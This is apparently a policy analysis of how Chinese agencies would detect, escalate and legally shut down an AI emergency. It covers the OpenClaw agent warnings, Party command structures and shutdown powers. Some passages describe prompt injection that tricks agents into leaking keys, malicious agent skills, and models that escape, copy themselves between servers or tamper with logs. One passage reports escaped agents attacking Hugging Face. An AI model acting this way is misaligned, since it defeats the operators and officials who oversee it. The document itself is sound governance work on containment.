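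The victims would still have to report the attack. They would describe an intrusion, and investigators might struggle to tell whether a model had carried it out, let alone which one. Companies that rent out computing power could more easily detect a model copying itself from server to server, because it would use a lot of their machines. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the authorities work with these companies to watch for such copying. A cloud company would struggle to tell a runaway model from a customer legitimately starting hundreds of copies of the same model, unless the customer helped.

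Members of the public could also report a danger. The incident measures encourage organisations and individuals to report serious incidents, and the CAC has opened a hotline, 12387, along with a website, an email address and a WeChat mini-program. The website and email address use CNCERT's domain, so its staff would probably be the first to see a tip. A hospital technician or an independent researcher could report a problem this way without waiting for a company to admit it. For the channel to work, the staff would have to recognise an unusual claim about an AI model as urgent among reports of scams and website failures.

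### OpenClaw

The best public evidence of how the agencies react to an AI warning comes from OpenClaw, a free AI agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It can manage a user's email and calendar and run commands on their computer. It appeared in November 2025 and became very popular in early 2026. Chinese users called running it "raising lobsters", after its mascot, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu began renting out servers for it.

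The MIIT was the first agency known to act. On 5 February 2026 it warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks, according to The Business Times' *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent*. The ministry said it had found users running the agent with inadequate security settings. It did not ban the agent, but told organisations to check which of their systems were open to the internet and to tighten identity checks.

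According to TechRadar's *Chinese government cracks down on in-office OpenClaw use over potential security risks*, CNCERT's notice followed earlier guidance from the MIIT's National Vulnerability Database. CNCERT warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages and trick the agent into revealing passwords or system keys. Zhang and colleagues quote its further warning that, even without an attacker, OpenClaw might misunderstand a user and "completely delete important information such as emails and core production data". They consider this a limited but real case of an AI system departing from its user's intentions.

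Several bodies then acted within about a week in March, as Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* recounts:

- The central government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Bloomberg.
- The MIIT's database published detailed guidelines, which it had written with agent providers and cybersecurity firms. Users were to run only the latest official version, give it as few permissions as possible and keep its activity logs switched on.
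- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology said it would start trials of standards for trustworthy agents later that month.
- The central bank called for "prudent, safe and orderly" management of AI in finance.

The AIIA also issued guidance, telling organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down anything abnormal as soon as they found it.

Nobody visibly coordinated all this. The press reports attribute the restriction on state bodies to the central government or to unnamed regulators, and no agency appears to have issued a joint warning or said it was leading. The timing in March could mean that someone was coordinating the agencies privately, or that each was reacting to the same surge in use. The advice was at least consistent, since all the agencies were worried about excessive permissions and careless installation.

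Longgang district in Shenzhen was consulting on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for OpenClaw applications in the same week that the central government told its own offices to keep the program off their computers. The two policies can coexist because the warning covered only office computers. They would be much harder to reconcile in an emergency, when a local official who had just paid companies to install an agent might be slow to tell them to remove it.

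The agencies acted about three months after OpenClaw first appeared and within weeks of its becoming popular. That is quick for ordinary regulation. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies with extraordinary speed, but that people were adopting agents even faster. A response that took weeks would be far too slow in an AI emergency, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because OpenClaw never caused a disaster that required a response within hours.

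The OpenClaw case also shows some of the gaps described above. Its maker was abroad, its code was public, and people ran copies on their own machines, so no Chinese developer was in a position to report the problem. The MIIT found insecure copies itself, presumably by searching for systems exposed to the internet. Officials could use the same method to find unsafe installations of another popular agent, but it would not help them find a model that was hiding or one running on a machine with no visible connection to the internet.

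### The joint guidelines of May 2026

Three months after the MIIT's first warning, the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT jointly issued the guidelines on AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. The timing suggests that OpenClaw influenced the guidelines, though ministries usually take months to agree on a joint document and may have started this one before the agent became popular.

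The earlier notices about OpenClaw mostly covered how to install and configure one program safely, whereas the guidelines also cover how developers build agents. The NDRC, which had no visible part in the earlier warnings, issued the guidelines with the two agencies that run the main technical channels. That gave the economic planners a say in how China controls agents, as well as in how quickly it adopts them. Three agencies have now publicly accepted the same description of the danger, which should prevent some disagreement if an agent escapes its user's control.

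A developer that can interrupt its agents, as the guidelines recommend, would also be better able to report problems. Software that can interrupt an agent must first detect that something is wrong, and it can record what the agent did, which a first report to the CAC must include. The decision to report is still the weak point, because an engineer who stopped a misbehaving agent in time might reasonably conclude that no incident had taken place.

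The agencies continued to issue separate alerts after May. On 10 June CNCERT warned about malicious "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do, because some of them tricked users into running software that mined cryptocurrency and exposed sensitive data (Chang, 2026, *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*). In July the MIIT warned through its database of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, a coding tool from the American company Anthropic. According to China Economic Review's *China issues security alert over Claude Code* (2026), the ministry alleged that the tool could send users' locations and identifying details to remote servers without their consent, and advised them to uninstall it or upgrade to a version without the alleged backdoor.

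## How a case would reach the Party leadership and who would take command

Under the reporting rules, the CAC should learn of a serious incident within about five hours of a company noticing it. The rules set no deadlines for the steps above the CAC, where senior leaders would have to decide whether they faced a national emergency and who should run the response. The shortest known path runs from the CAC through Cai Qi to Xi Jinping. If the leaders judged the danger grave enough, they would probably create a temporary command led by the premier, as they did for Covid-19 in January 2020. That outbreak is the best-documented recent case of a new danger being reported up through the Chinese system. The leaders moved very quickly once they had decided to act, but by then more than three weeks had passed since the first hospital report.

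### Routes to the top

Suppose a model developed in Hangzhou has copied itself to outside servers, and the company tells Zhejiang's cyberspace office. That office reports to the CAC in Beijing, but it also works for the province's own leaders. Provinces have cyberspace commissions that mirror the national one. In Henan, the provincial Party secretary chairs the commission and the governor is his deputy there, according to a Xinhua report on a September 2026 meeting. Five agencies reported to the secretary at that meeting: the cyberspace office, the industry department, the police, the data bureau and the communications administration. He could overrule all five, whereas their parent bodies in Beijing have to persuade one another.

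The Henan meeting also suggests what provinces watch for. The Party secretary, Liu Ning, told officials to treat online public opinion as the "first alarm" and to improve their "first response" to it. The only mention of AI was a clause on the security risks of AI applications. A province working this way would quickly notice thousands of complaints about a chatbot, but it could miss a model copying itself between servers, which might produce no complaints. Liu also asked for information sharing, joint assessment, coordinated handling and joint law enforcement. Zhuang's *Qiushi* article lists the same four measures in the same order, so the provinces probably work from a common template and Henan is a fair guide to Zhejiang.

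Zhejiang's leaders would worry about having to tell Beijing that one of the province's most admired companies had lost control of its product, a concern Henan's leaders might not share.

A ministry that found the danger first would use a different route. Sheehan writes that the ministries dealing with AI all report up to a Party commission as well as the State Council. A warning from MIIT would probably go to Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier for industry. Zhang belongs to the Politburo but not to its Standing Committee, so he would have to persuade someone above him. A warning from MOST would reach Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Standing Committee and could raise it there himself.

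The security services can reach the Party leadership through the Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs. The armed forces have a separate channel through the Central Military Commission, which commands the military. Since 2018 its science and technology arm has had "rapid response groups" that look for useful commercial technology in cities such as Shenzhen, Chongqing and Xi'an. The Asia Society thinks these groups give the military a direct way to track frontier AI and pass its assessments upward. Their job is to find technology the military can use, so any warning of an emergency would be a by-product. A warning would still have a short path to Xi. After his purges, the Central Military Commission has only one member other than Xi, General Zhang Shengmin, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

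A written report from any agency would probably reach Cai before Xi. Cai directs the Party's General Office, which handles documents, meetings, travel and security for the top leaders, according to 聯合新聞網's *習近平「超級幕僚長」蔡奇把關忠誠新血助完成2大業 曾訪台灣讚這事*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times profile. Because he also oversees the cyberspace system, the Asia Society expects the CAC's assessments of AI threats to move quickly toward the top. Anything else Cai considers urgent should move quickly too. But he could delay a warning he found premature or badly explained, unless another member of the Standing Committee had heard of it separately.

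### Three commissions with a claim

The cyberspace, national security, and science and technology commissions could each claim a role in the response, either running it or only supplying the staff who prepare the leaders' decisions.

| Commission | Chair | Office | Remit | Published emergency role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Cai Qi, according to press reports | The CAC | Online content, cybersecurity, digital policy | Its office coordinates the response to cyber incidents |
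| Central National Security Commission | Xi Jinping | Probably within the Party's General Office | National security in a very broad sense | Directs ministries and localities in events that endanger national security |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang | MOST | Research strategy and major projects | None |

The cyberspace commission has the most practical claim to take command because its office already has a plan, a duty system and contacts with the companies, though the plan covers only cyber incidents.

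The national security commission has the strongest legal claim to lead the response. Under Article 63 of the National Security Law of 2015, ministries and local governments activate their emergency plans under the unified direction of the "central national security leading body" when a major event endangers national security. Scholars generally take this body to be the commission. The law does not define such events in detail, so the leaders could easily count a runaway model as one. In May 2023 Xi chaired a commission meeting that called for better governance of the security of network data and AI, according to the official report, and approved a document on a national system for monitoring risks and giving early warning. Cai attended as one of three vice-chairs, along with Premier Li Qiang and Zhao Leji, the head of the legislature. He helped to set up the commission in 2014, according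 to 聯合新聞網.

The commission's daily work is largely secret. It has no known staff who could examine a model, so it would need the MSS, the police or the CAC to explain what had happened. Xi chairs it, which makes it hard for any ministry to ignore, but he would have to find the time to use it.

The Central Science and Technology Commission is the weakest candidate for command. The Asia Society describes it as a strategic coordinator that finds promising local policy experiments and spreads them. That work takes years. In an emergency, the commission would mainly be useful as a way for scientists to reach Ding.

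Economic damage would bring in the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs with Li Qiang as his deputy. He Lifeng, the vice premier who heads the commission's office, would want to be involved in decisions if a misbehaving model had spread through the banks or if suspending it would stop payments.

### Cai, Ding, He and Zhang

Four members of the Politburo have portfolios that overlap on AI, and only Cai's has visibly grown since mid-2026. In June he took over the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. *Xi Jinping’s ‘chief of staff’ Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm* (Ma, 2026) reports that the post also gives him oversight of how the Party trains and selects them. Two weeks later he became president of the National Academy of Governance, according to Xinhua. Andrew Polk, a co-founder of the consultancy Trivium China, found it unusual for one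 person to hold so many critical Party functions, from operations to ideology to the management of officials. *Uncle Cai’s growing empire* (Polk, 2026) also calls him a key decision-maker on national security.

These posts would help Cai in an emergency. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, told the New York Times that Cai can speak for Xi, an extremely rare asset in Chinese politics. If Cai called a provincial Party secretary, the secretary would assume that Xi wanted what Cai was asking for. But the secretary might be slower to call Cai with embarrassing news, because Cai now has a say in promotions.

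Ding ranks sixth, one place below Cai. As executive vice premier he oversees economic planning, public finance and research, and his State Council portfolio includes the NDRC and the finance ministry. His public work on AI is mostly about growth. In October 2026 he opened a new state-owned data company and said it would help China seize the opportunities of AI, according to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*. The same month he told business leaders who advise Tsinghua University that China should develop, use and govern AI well, Xinhua reported. Both were ceremonial occasions, so they are poor evidence of how he would weigh a real danger.

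He Lifeng, who oversees finance and trade, was vice-chair and then chair of the NDRC between 2014 and 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie now runs it. Sheehan therefore links the NDRC to three senior leaders, He, Ding and Li Qiang, but says he does not know the combined effect of these ties. Having several patrons probably helps the NDRC in ordinary policymaking, but in an emergency it might get instructions from all three. Zhang Guoqing exerts influence through the MIIT and the state-owned firms.

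The equal-rank problem comes up again at this level. Suppose Cai wanted to suspend a model across the country and Ding wanted to wait because factories and hospitals depended on it. Neither can give the other orders. Li Qiang could settle the dispute if it were purely state business, but the cyberspace commission belongs to the Party, so it would probably go to Xi.

None of the four is known to have lost his post in the second half of 2026. Cai was still on the Standing Committee and the Secretariat on 2 November, according to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official urges full promotion of Party plenum's guiding principles* (2026). In late October the Central Committee promoted General Zhang to the Politburo, which until then had no one from the armed forces. Xinhua reported that the State Council made Yu Xiaohui a vice minister of the MIIT in September. If this is the Yu Xiaohui who ran CAICT, the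 institute that tests coding models, the ministry now has a senior official who understands such tests, which would slightly narrow the gap between expertise and authority.

These arrangements may not last beyond the next Party congress, due in the second half of 2027. If the Party keeps to its age norms, more than two-thirds of the roughly 200 full members of the Central Committee would retire then, according to the New York Times profile. Whatever the four have privately agreed about AI could lapse with the reshuffle.

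The purges will also affect what officials are willing to report. Neil Thomas, who studies Chinese politics at Asia Policy, calculated that only 74% of members attended the October meeting, the lowest rate since Mao. NPR reports that the crackdown now extends to officials who perform badly. An official who hid a runaway model would take an enormous risk, but one who reported a false alarm about a leading Chinese company might also look incompetent. It is hard to say which fear would be stronger if the official had to decide quickly on incomplete evidence.

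### Covid-19, December 2019 to February 2020

The official chronology comes mainly from *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*, a white paper that the State Council's information office published in June 2020, and from a speech that Xi gave to the Standing Committee on 3 February. Both are the leadership's own account, given when the public was already angry about the delay, so the leaders had good reason to date their involvement as early as they could.

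- **27 December 2019.** A Wuhan hospital reported several cases of unexplained pneumonia to its district's disease control centre.
- **31 December.** The National Health Commission sent experts to Wuhan, and the city announced 27 cases.
- **7 January 2020.** Xi gave instructions on the outbreak at a Standing Committee meeting, by his own later account. The public report of that meeting had not mentioned it.
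- **14 January.** The head of the health commission told provincial officials, in a closed teleconference, that this was the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003. The Associated Press obtained documents describing the call.
- **20 January.** The respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan said on television that the virus was passing between people. Xi's instructions appeared in public, and the State Council's joint prevention and control mechanism began work.
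- **22 January.** Xi told Hubei, Wuhan's province, to impose strict controls on people leaving. Wuhan closed its transport links the next morning.
- **25 January.** The Standing Committee created a central leading group for the epidemic, a temporary Party body. Premier Li Keqiang chaired its first meeting a day later.

The first delay happened at the local level. After SARS, China had built an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases straight to the national disease control centre, but in Wuhan local health officials took charge of the early reports and decided which cases counted. The city announced no new cases for much of the first half of January, while it and the province were holding their annual political meetings. On 3 January police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group. The mayor later said on state television that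 a local government could release information about the outbreak only with authorisation. Ran Ran and Yan Jian (2021) studied the aftermath in *When Transparency Meets Accountability: How the Fight against the COVID-19 Pandemic Became a Blame Game in Wuhan*.

The National Health Commission was the recognised lead for epidemics throughout this period. It could send experts, set diagnostic criteria and advise hospitals, and it could warn the provinces, as it did on 14 January. But it had the same rank as Hubei, so it could not order the province to close a city. It also had no power over the railways or the police.

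The joint mechanism of 20 January improved on this by bringing 32 departments together. Transport officials, police and customs could share the work with doctors, and working groups took on treatment, research, publicity and supplies. But the health commission still led it, so one ministry was coordinating others of equal rank. Such a body works well when the departments agree on what to do and only need to divide the work.

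The leading group of 25 January was different because it acted for the Standing Committee. It could give orders to ministries and provinces, and at its first meeting it decided to extend the Lunar New Year holiday nationwide. The leadership also sent a vice premier, Sun Chunlan, to Hubei with a steering group. More than 40,000 medical workers went to the province from elsewhere in China, and in February the Party replaced Hubei's Party secretary. The health commission could not have done any of this. The joint mechanism stayed in place and handled much of the daily work under the leading group.

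Premier Li Keqiang headed the nine-person leading group for COVID-19, with Wang Huning as his deputy. The health minister was not a member. Wang ranked fifth in the Party, ran the Secretariat and oversaw ideology, as Cai does now. Ding was a member as head of the General Office, a post Cai now holds, and Cai was a member as Beijing's Party secretary. If the leaders reused this pattern for AI, Li Qiang, the current premier, would be in charge and Cai would be his deputy. This is an inference from one case, but it is a better guide than anything in the published plans.

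Xi's order restricting departures from Hubei in late January came three days before the leading group existed. The group organised what followed but had no part in the decision. The National Security Commission, by then six years old, had no visible role in any of this. In an AI emergency, too, the first drastic order might come as a personal instruction from Xi, passed on by Cai, before anyone had agreed who would sit on the command.

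*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) used data on people's movements to model the spread of the virus. It estimated that acting one week earlier would have cut the number of cases by 66%, and three weeks earlier by 95%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and acting earlier would have required officials to be willing to act on much thinner evidence. The estimates still show how much of the damage can depend on what happens in the weeks before a command exists.

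### Slow reports or quick commands

People who study Chinese policymaking disagree about how much the divisions among agencies matter in a crisis. The Asia Society's 2026 analysis argues that they matter a great deal for AI, because frontier AI touches growth, security, ideology, diplomacy and the military, so many institutions can claim a role while "ownership remains blurred". On this account, nobody would have a clear duty to call a strange event an emergency, or clearly be at fault for staying silent.

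That analysis is about whether China can sustain talks with the United States on AI, so applying it to a crisis takes some stretching. It also predicts that the CAC's warnings would rise fast, so it does not claim that bad news would travel slowly. Its argument is much stronger on who is responsible than on delay. Those who expect delay need other evidence, and Wuhan is the obvious place to look.

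Others put more weight on the Party bodies and leaders above the ministries. Xi has moved important policy fields into Party commissions, and Sheehan describes the 2023 revival of the science and technology commission as a political consolidation that took the subject away from a ministry. In Lieberthal's older account of fragmented authority, too, the top leaders were free to decide as they liked. The response to the coronavirus in late January 2020 fits this view well. Five days after the public first heard that the virus spread between people, Beijing had sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, and set up a command that every ministry had to obey.

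The days before that are hard to explain. If Xi's account is accurate, the news reached him within 11 days of the first hospital report, and another 13 days passed before the leadership acted in public. Slow reporting could explain the first delay but not the second. During the second, experts were still unsure how easily the virus spread, and stopping travel just before the Lunar New Year would have been very disruptive. If the leaders had heard very little on 7 January, more of the blame belongs to Wuhan and Hubei. Outsiders can't tell how much the leaders had heard, because nobody has published the reports Xi saw.

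In either case, the critical step was turning a worrying report into a judgement the leaders trusted. For Covid-19, that judgement came from Zhong's group of experts, who visited Wuhan shortly before he spoke on television. An AI emergency would need something similar. China has scientists of the right standing, such as Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and has signed international statements on AI red lines. But there is no recognised body that the leaders would automatically turn to, and scientists could not judge much without the developer's logs and the model itself. The Asia Society's complaint that no agency combines expertise with authority applies most strongly here.

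The view that a command would form quickly is probably right about what happens after the leaders decide, while the Asia Society's view is a better guide to what happens before. Both could remain true for a long time. If Xi has deliberately divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders, as the Asia Society believes, he may prefer a temporary command that he supervises himself to a permanent AI agency that could become powerful.

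### What carries over to AI

Some of the Covid-19 experience should apply. Local officials will still be reluctant to report something that embarrasses them, and a lead agency will still be unable to command a province. The leaders know how to set up a two-level structure, in which a Party group makes the decisions and a joint mechanism carries them out, and several of them have taken part in one. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, almost all of the Covid-19 experience would apply, including the early confusion about what was making people ill.

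Other parts of the comparison with the 2019 Wuhan outbreak fit badly. The health commission was the undisputed lead from the first day, and the system still took weeks to act. An AI emergency might begin with agencies arguing over which of them should call the first meeting. The leaders could close Wuhan's stations and airport, but an AI model isn't confined to one city. The doctors who first saw the danger in 2019 had no stake in the virus, while the first people to see the danger in an AI model would be employees of the company that built it, with a product and a reputation to protect.

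Speed is the biggest difference. The leading group was set up 29 days after the first hospital report, and even the quick phase, from Zhong's announcement to the closing of Wuhan, took three days. Copying a model to another data centre can take hours or less, so an escaped model could have made copies in several countries before a leading group first met. The response on the first night would therefore depend on the company's own engineers, the CAC's emergency staff and whichever leaders they could reach.

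An AI emergency would be easier to handle than a virus outbreak in some ways. Servers keep records, so investigators might learn in hours what took epidemiologists weeks, if the model had not tampered with the logs. They could repeat a test the same evening. Officials have also learned recently how much harm delay can do. Some AI dangers are slow, such as the gradual misuse of a model whose weights are already public, and would give the leaders time to form a command in the usual way.

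If the leaders decided faster, they would also have worse evidence. In 2020 they could wait for experts to visit the hospitals and report back. With an AI model that might be spreading, they would have to choose between a damaging overreaction and a dangerous delay while the developer was still arguing about whether its test had been faulty. They could prepare by agreeing in advance on who may wake Cai or Xi and on what evidence, which the published plans do not cover.

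## Which agencies can order a model or a network shut down

Chinese officials could take most public AI services offline without waiting for Xi or Cai. The CAC and several ministries can order a company to suspend a service, the police can detain people who attack networks, and a government leading an emergency response can ban the use of equipment and close premises. Restricting communications across a region is the only measure likely to matter in the first hours that needs the State Council's approval. These powers work best against a model that a Chinese company runs on servers in mainland China. They are weaker against a model still in the laboratory, and they have almost no effect on copies that other people have downloaded or that run abroad.

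### Who may order what

Three texts cover most of the relevant law. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the generative AI rules in English. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates that law as amended in October 2025. Wei's *Emergency Response Law 2024 Revision Comparison* (2024) sets the final Chinese text beside two earlier drafts.

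| Measure | Who can order it | Legal basis | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a public AI service | The CAC or another department in charge | Generative AI measures, Art. 21 | None stated; usually follows an order to correct |
| Close a website or app, or revoke a licence | The department in charge | Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 64, 65 and 69 | None stated; only for listed violations |
| Block a foreign AI service | The CAC, through other bodies | Generative AI measures, Art. 20 | None stated |
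| Make a network operator contain an incident | No agency named; probably the CAC, MIIT or MPS | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 57 | None stated |
| Cut off one customer's computing or telecoms service | Probably the MIIT, through the operator | No specific power in the Cybersecurity Law; Art. 57 after an incident | None stated |
| Restrict communications in a region | No agency named | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 60 | State Council |
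| Detain a person for up to 15 days | MPS | Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 66 and 68 | None stated |
| Requisition equipment and premises | Governments from county level up, and their departments | Emergency Response Law, Arts. 12 and 76 | None stated; the owner gets compensation |
| Ban the use of equipment, close premises, halt business activity | The government leading the response | Emergency Response Law, Art. 73 | None stated; it must report upward |
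| Control the electricity supply in an area | The government handling a social security event | Emergency Response Law, Art. 74 | None stated |
| Take emergency measures to protect the economy | The State Council or a department it authorises | Emergency Response Law, Art. 75 | State Council |
| Declare a state of emergency | The State Council or the legislature's standing committee | Emergency Response Law, Art. 103 | A decision by either body |

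"None stated" means only that the text requires no outside approval. An official would almost certainly check with a superior before shutting down a famous company's product.

### Suspending an AI service

Under Article 21 of the generative AI measures, the department in charge normally starts with a warning, public criticism or a deadline for correcting the problem. It can order the company to suspend the service if the company refuses to make the correction or "the circumstances are serious". An attack by a model on a payment network would surely count as serious, so the agency could order a suspension without first setting a deadline.

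A less obvious weakness of the article is that its own penalties apply only where the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes set none. The Cybersecurity Law already sets a fine for a company that leaves a security flaw unrepaired, so the company's lawyers could argue that the agency may fine it but not suspend its service. Few Chinese companies would press that argument during a crisis, but one that thought the alarm was false might.

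The fines are small for a large developer, with a maximum of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) even when a failure to respond has exceptionally severe consequences. The Cybersecurity Law reserves closure for other violations, such as ignoring an order to delete banned content or letting users sign up without proving their identity. Agencies therefore have firmer legal grounds to close a company's app for refusing to remove a banned post than for refusing to repair a dangerous model. This fits Zhang and colleagues' judgement that current Chinese rules mainly target content and security harms, with less attention to catastrophic ones.

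Article 21 also does not specify which department is in charge. Seven agencies issued the measures, including the CAC, the NDRC, the MIIT, the MPS and MOST, and each acts within its own duties. The CAC keeps the register of services, so it would probably sign the order. If it hesitated, another agency could step in, but a company might also receive conflicting requests. For example, the police might want a service to keep running for a few hours so they could trace the person misusing it.

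Delisting an app is a weaker measure. Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law requires app stores to stop offering software once they know it contains malicious programs or banned information. An agency could presumably trigger this duty by notifying the store. Removal stops new downloads, but people who already have the app keep it, and the model continues to run on the developer's servers.

### Containing an incident on a network

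For an AI-run cyberattack, Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law is probably the quickest route to a shutdown. After a cybersecurity incident, network operators must take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading. The law defines a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. That includes the developer, the cloud company that rents out the servers and the telecoms operator that connects them, so officials could use Article 57 for all three. An operator that failed to respond would face the fines described above.

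Article 58 can be used earlier, when a network merely poses "relatively significant security risks". Departments at provincial level or above can summon the head of the company, who must then take the measures the departments require. The penalties chapter does not mention this article, but the company would still have reason to comply, since the same officials decide on its registrations and inspections.

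The Cybersecurity Law gives the MIIT no separate power to cut off a customer. The ministry would have to tell a cloud or telecoms company to contain an incident under Article 57, and the company would disconnect the customer. The law leaves the ministry's exact duties to other laws and regulations, so telecoms licensing rules may give it stronger powers. The MIIT already supervises the big operators, which would probably act on a phone call before asking for the paperwork.

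Article 60 allows temporary limits on communications in specified regions if the State Council decides on or approves them. The limits must be meant to protect national security and public order or to deal with major social security events. In CSET's translation these are alternative grounds, so officials wouldn't first have to reclassify a cyber incident as terrorism. Blocking a few addresses probably falls under Article 57 and doesn't need the State Council's approval. It is less clear which article covers disconnecting an entire data centre that serves thousands of unrelated customers, and a cautious telecoms official might insist on the State Council's approval first.

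### Police, equipment and electricity

Article 66 lets the police detain people who break into networks, steal data or supply tools made specifically for such attacks. It covers conduct too minor to be a crime and allows detention for up to five days, or five to fifteen in more serious cases. Criminal procedure would govern conduct serious enough to be a crime, presumably including the seizure of servers as evidence. If a model escaped during a safety test and nobody intended an attack, these powers would be less useful than Article 30, which requires network operators to give technical support to the police and the state security agencies. Operators must also keep network logs for at least six months.

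Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) allows county governments and their departments to requisition equipment, facilities and premises when the need is urgent. They do not have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing, but they must return the property and pay for its use. Officials could use this power to take control of the servers holding a suspect model, or to borrow computing power for a hospital whose own system they had switched off.

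Article 73 of the same law is broader. In a natural disaster, accident or public health event, the government leading the response can ban or restrict the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activity that could make the harm worse. It can also require people with particular expertise to provide their services, which would let officials bring in engineers from a university or a rival company to check the developer's claims. Article 83 lets officials demand the information they need for the response.

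Article 73 does not mention AI, and it lists communications only among the damaged public facilities for governments to repair. NPC Observer's *June 2024* (2024), a newsletter on China's legislature, helps explain why. In April 2020 the legislature put the revision on a special plan to fix gaps that Covid-19 had exposed, and the new text codified measures from the Covid-19 response. Article 73 therefore covers restrictions on people's movement in detail. Still, the word "equipment" is broad enough to include a server.

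How officials classify the event makes only a small practical difference to their powers. Article 73 would apply to a cyber incident, which the National Plan classes as an accident. Article 74 would apply to terrorism, and only that article expressly lets a government control an area's electricity supply. But a government acting under Article 73 could still order the data centre to switch off the machines, and would need to control the power supply only if the data centre refused.

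### Shutting down a hosted model

No published rule sets the order in which officials should approach the companies involved. The sensible order starts with whoever can stop the model most precisely:

1. **The developer.** Its engineers can stop the model's processes, cancel the keys that customers' software uses to reach it and withdraw an agent's permissions. They also know which machines the model runs on. The generative AI measures cover services offered through programming interfaces, so a suspension order would reach business customers as well as the public chatbot. If the developer cooperated, this step could take minutes.
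2. **The cloud provider.** It can shut down the rented machines if the developer refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its own accounts. It sees which customer rents a machine more easily than what is running on it, so it might miss a copy that the model had started under another customer's name. Officials would want it to save the contents of the machines first, because switching them off could destroy evidence.
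3. **The telecoms operator.** It can cut the connection between the data centre and the outside world. The model would keep running, but it could no longer reach a hospital's network or send out more copies. Every other customer on the same connection would go offline too.

The approach would probably work quickly if all three companies were under Chinese regulation and agreed about the danger. Provincial boundaries would cause some trouble, because Zhejiang could give orders to a developer in Hangzhou but not to a data centre in Guizhou. A national cloud company, however, could shut down machines in both provinces on one instruction from Beijing.

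A developer could also make these steps unnecessary by testing its ability to interrupt and block an agent before release. The joint guidelines of May 2026 already ask developers to have this ability. Officials would then only need to contact the engineer who can use it.

### Models not offered to the public

Officials can't use Article 21 to suspend an unreleased model, because the generative AI measures exempt it. The Cybersecurity Law still applies, because its definition of a network covers almost any set of connected computers that processes information, including a laboratory's training cluster. If the model broke into another system, officials could rely on Article 57, as they would for a model offered to the public.

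A model that has behaved alarmingly in tests but done no damage is a harder case. Article 58 fits best, if officials can describe the model as a security risk to a network. They should be able to do that for a model that is good at breaking into computers, but it would be harder for one that gives accurate advice on growing a biological virus, because the law defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and their data intact.

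The Emergency Response Law grants powers before an emergency begins, but they mostly protect the likely victims. After an orange or red warning, Article 67 lets local governments secure public utilities, evacuate people and close places that the event could harm. It does not list shutting down the source of the danger. Officials could instead argue that the emergency had already begun, because the law's definition includes sudden events that may cause serious harm. That reading would let them use the much stronger powers in Article 73.

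Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law leaves the security of military networks to the Central Military Commission, so the CAC could not rely on that law to shut down a model running on a military network.

### Copies of an open-weight model

If a developer has published a model's weights, ordering the developer to suspend its service stops only the copy on its own servers. Officials could also tell Chinese websites to take down the weights. The CAC could also suspend public services that other Chinese companies had built on the model, since a company offering a service is a provider under the measures even if it didn't train the model. Providers must explain their algorithms to inspectors, which would help the CAC identify the registered services that used the model.

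Agencies have few ways to shut down private copies of a model. A company that runs a copy only for its own staff is exempt from the generative AI measures, and an individual who runs one on a home computer has no registration. The police could search the computer of someone they suspected of an attack, but they would first have to identify a suspect. No known register lists the people who have downloaded a given model, and anyone with a copy can pass it on under a new name. Reuters reported in The Straits Times in September 2026 that experts warn people can modify and redistribute such models with little oversight.

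Some of those copies would be useful in the response. The model-sharing site Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the attack on it by escaped OpenAI agents in July, and had found more tightly restricted American models less useful for the work. Even if officials could enforce an order to delete every copy of a capable model, it might take a tool away from the people investigating the emergency.

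### Copies on foreign servers

The Cybersecurity Law covers networks in mainland China. According to CSET's notes, its term for the country's territory excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so the law would not ordinarily apply to a copy of a model on a rented server in Hong Kong.

The CAC could have such a copy blocked. Article 20 of the generative AI measures lets it ask other bodies to take technical measures against a foreign AI service that breaks Chinese rules, and Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law does the same for banned information from abroad. Both provisions are meant to keep users in China from reaching something. A block would do that quite well for a foreign chatbot, but it would be less reliable against a model attacking Chinese networks, because the model could switch to another address.

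Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law lets the police and other departments freeze the assets of foreigners whose activities severely harm China's cybersecurity, or impose other sanctions on them. That might persuade a foreign hosting company with assets in China to remove a copy of a runaway model, though not within hours. Switching the model off would still require the help of the host or a foreign government.

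### Documented uses

No Chinese agency is publicly known to have used these powers to shut down a frontier model in an emergency. A minor case reported by Huanqiu shows how officials begin when the danger is small. A Beijing company's app collected records of which other apps people installed and removed, even while it ran unused in the background. It also asked for unnecessary access to storage when users uploaded AI-generated profile pictures. The cyberspace authorities ordered the company to correct this, gave it a warning and fined it. AI was almost incidental to the case, and Huanqiu mentions no suspension.

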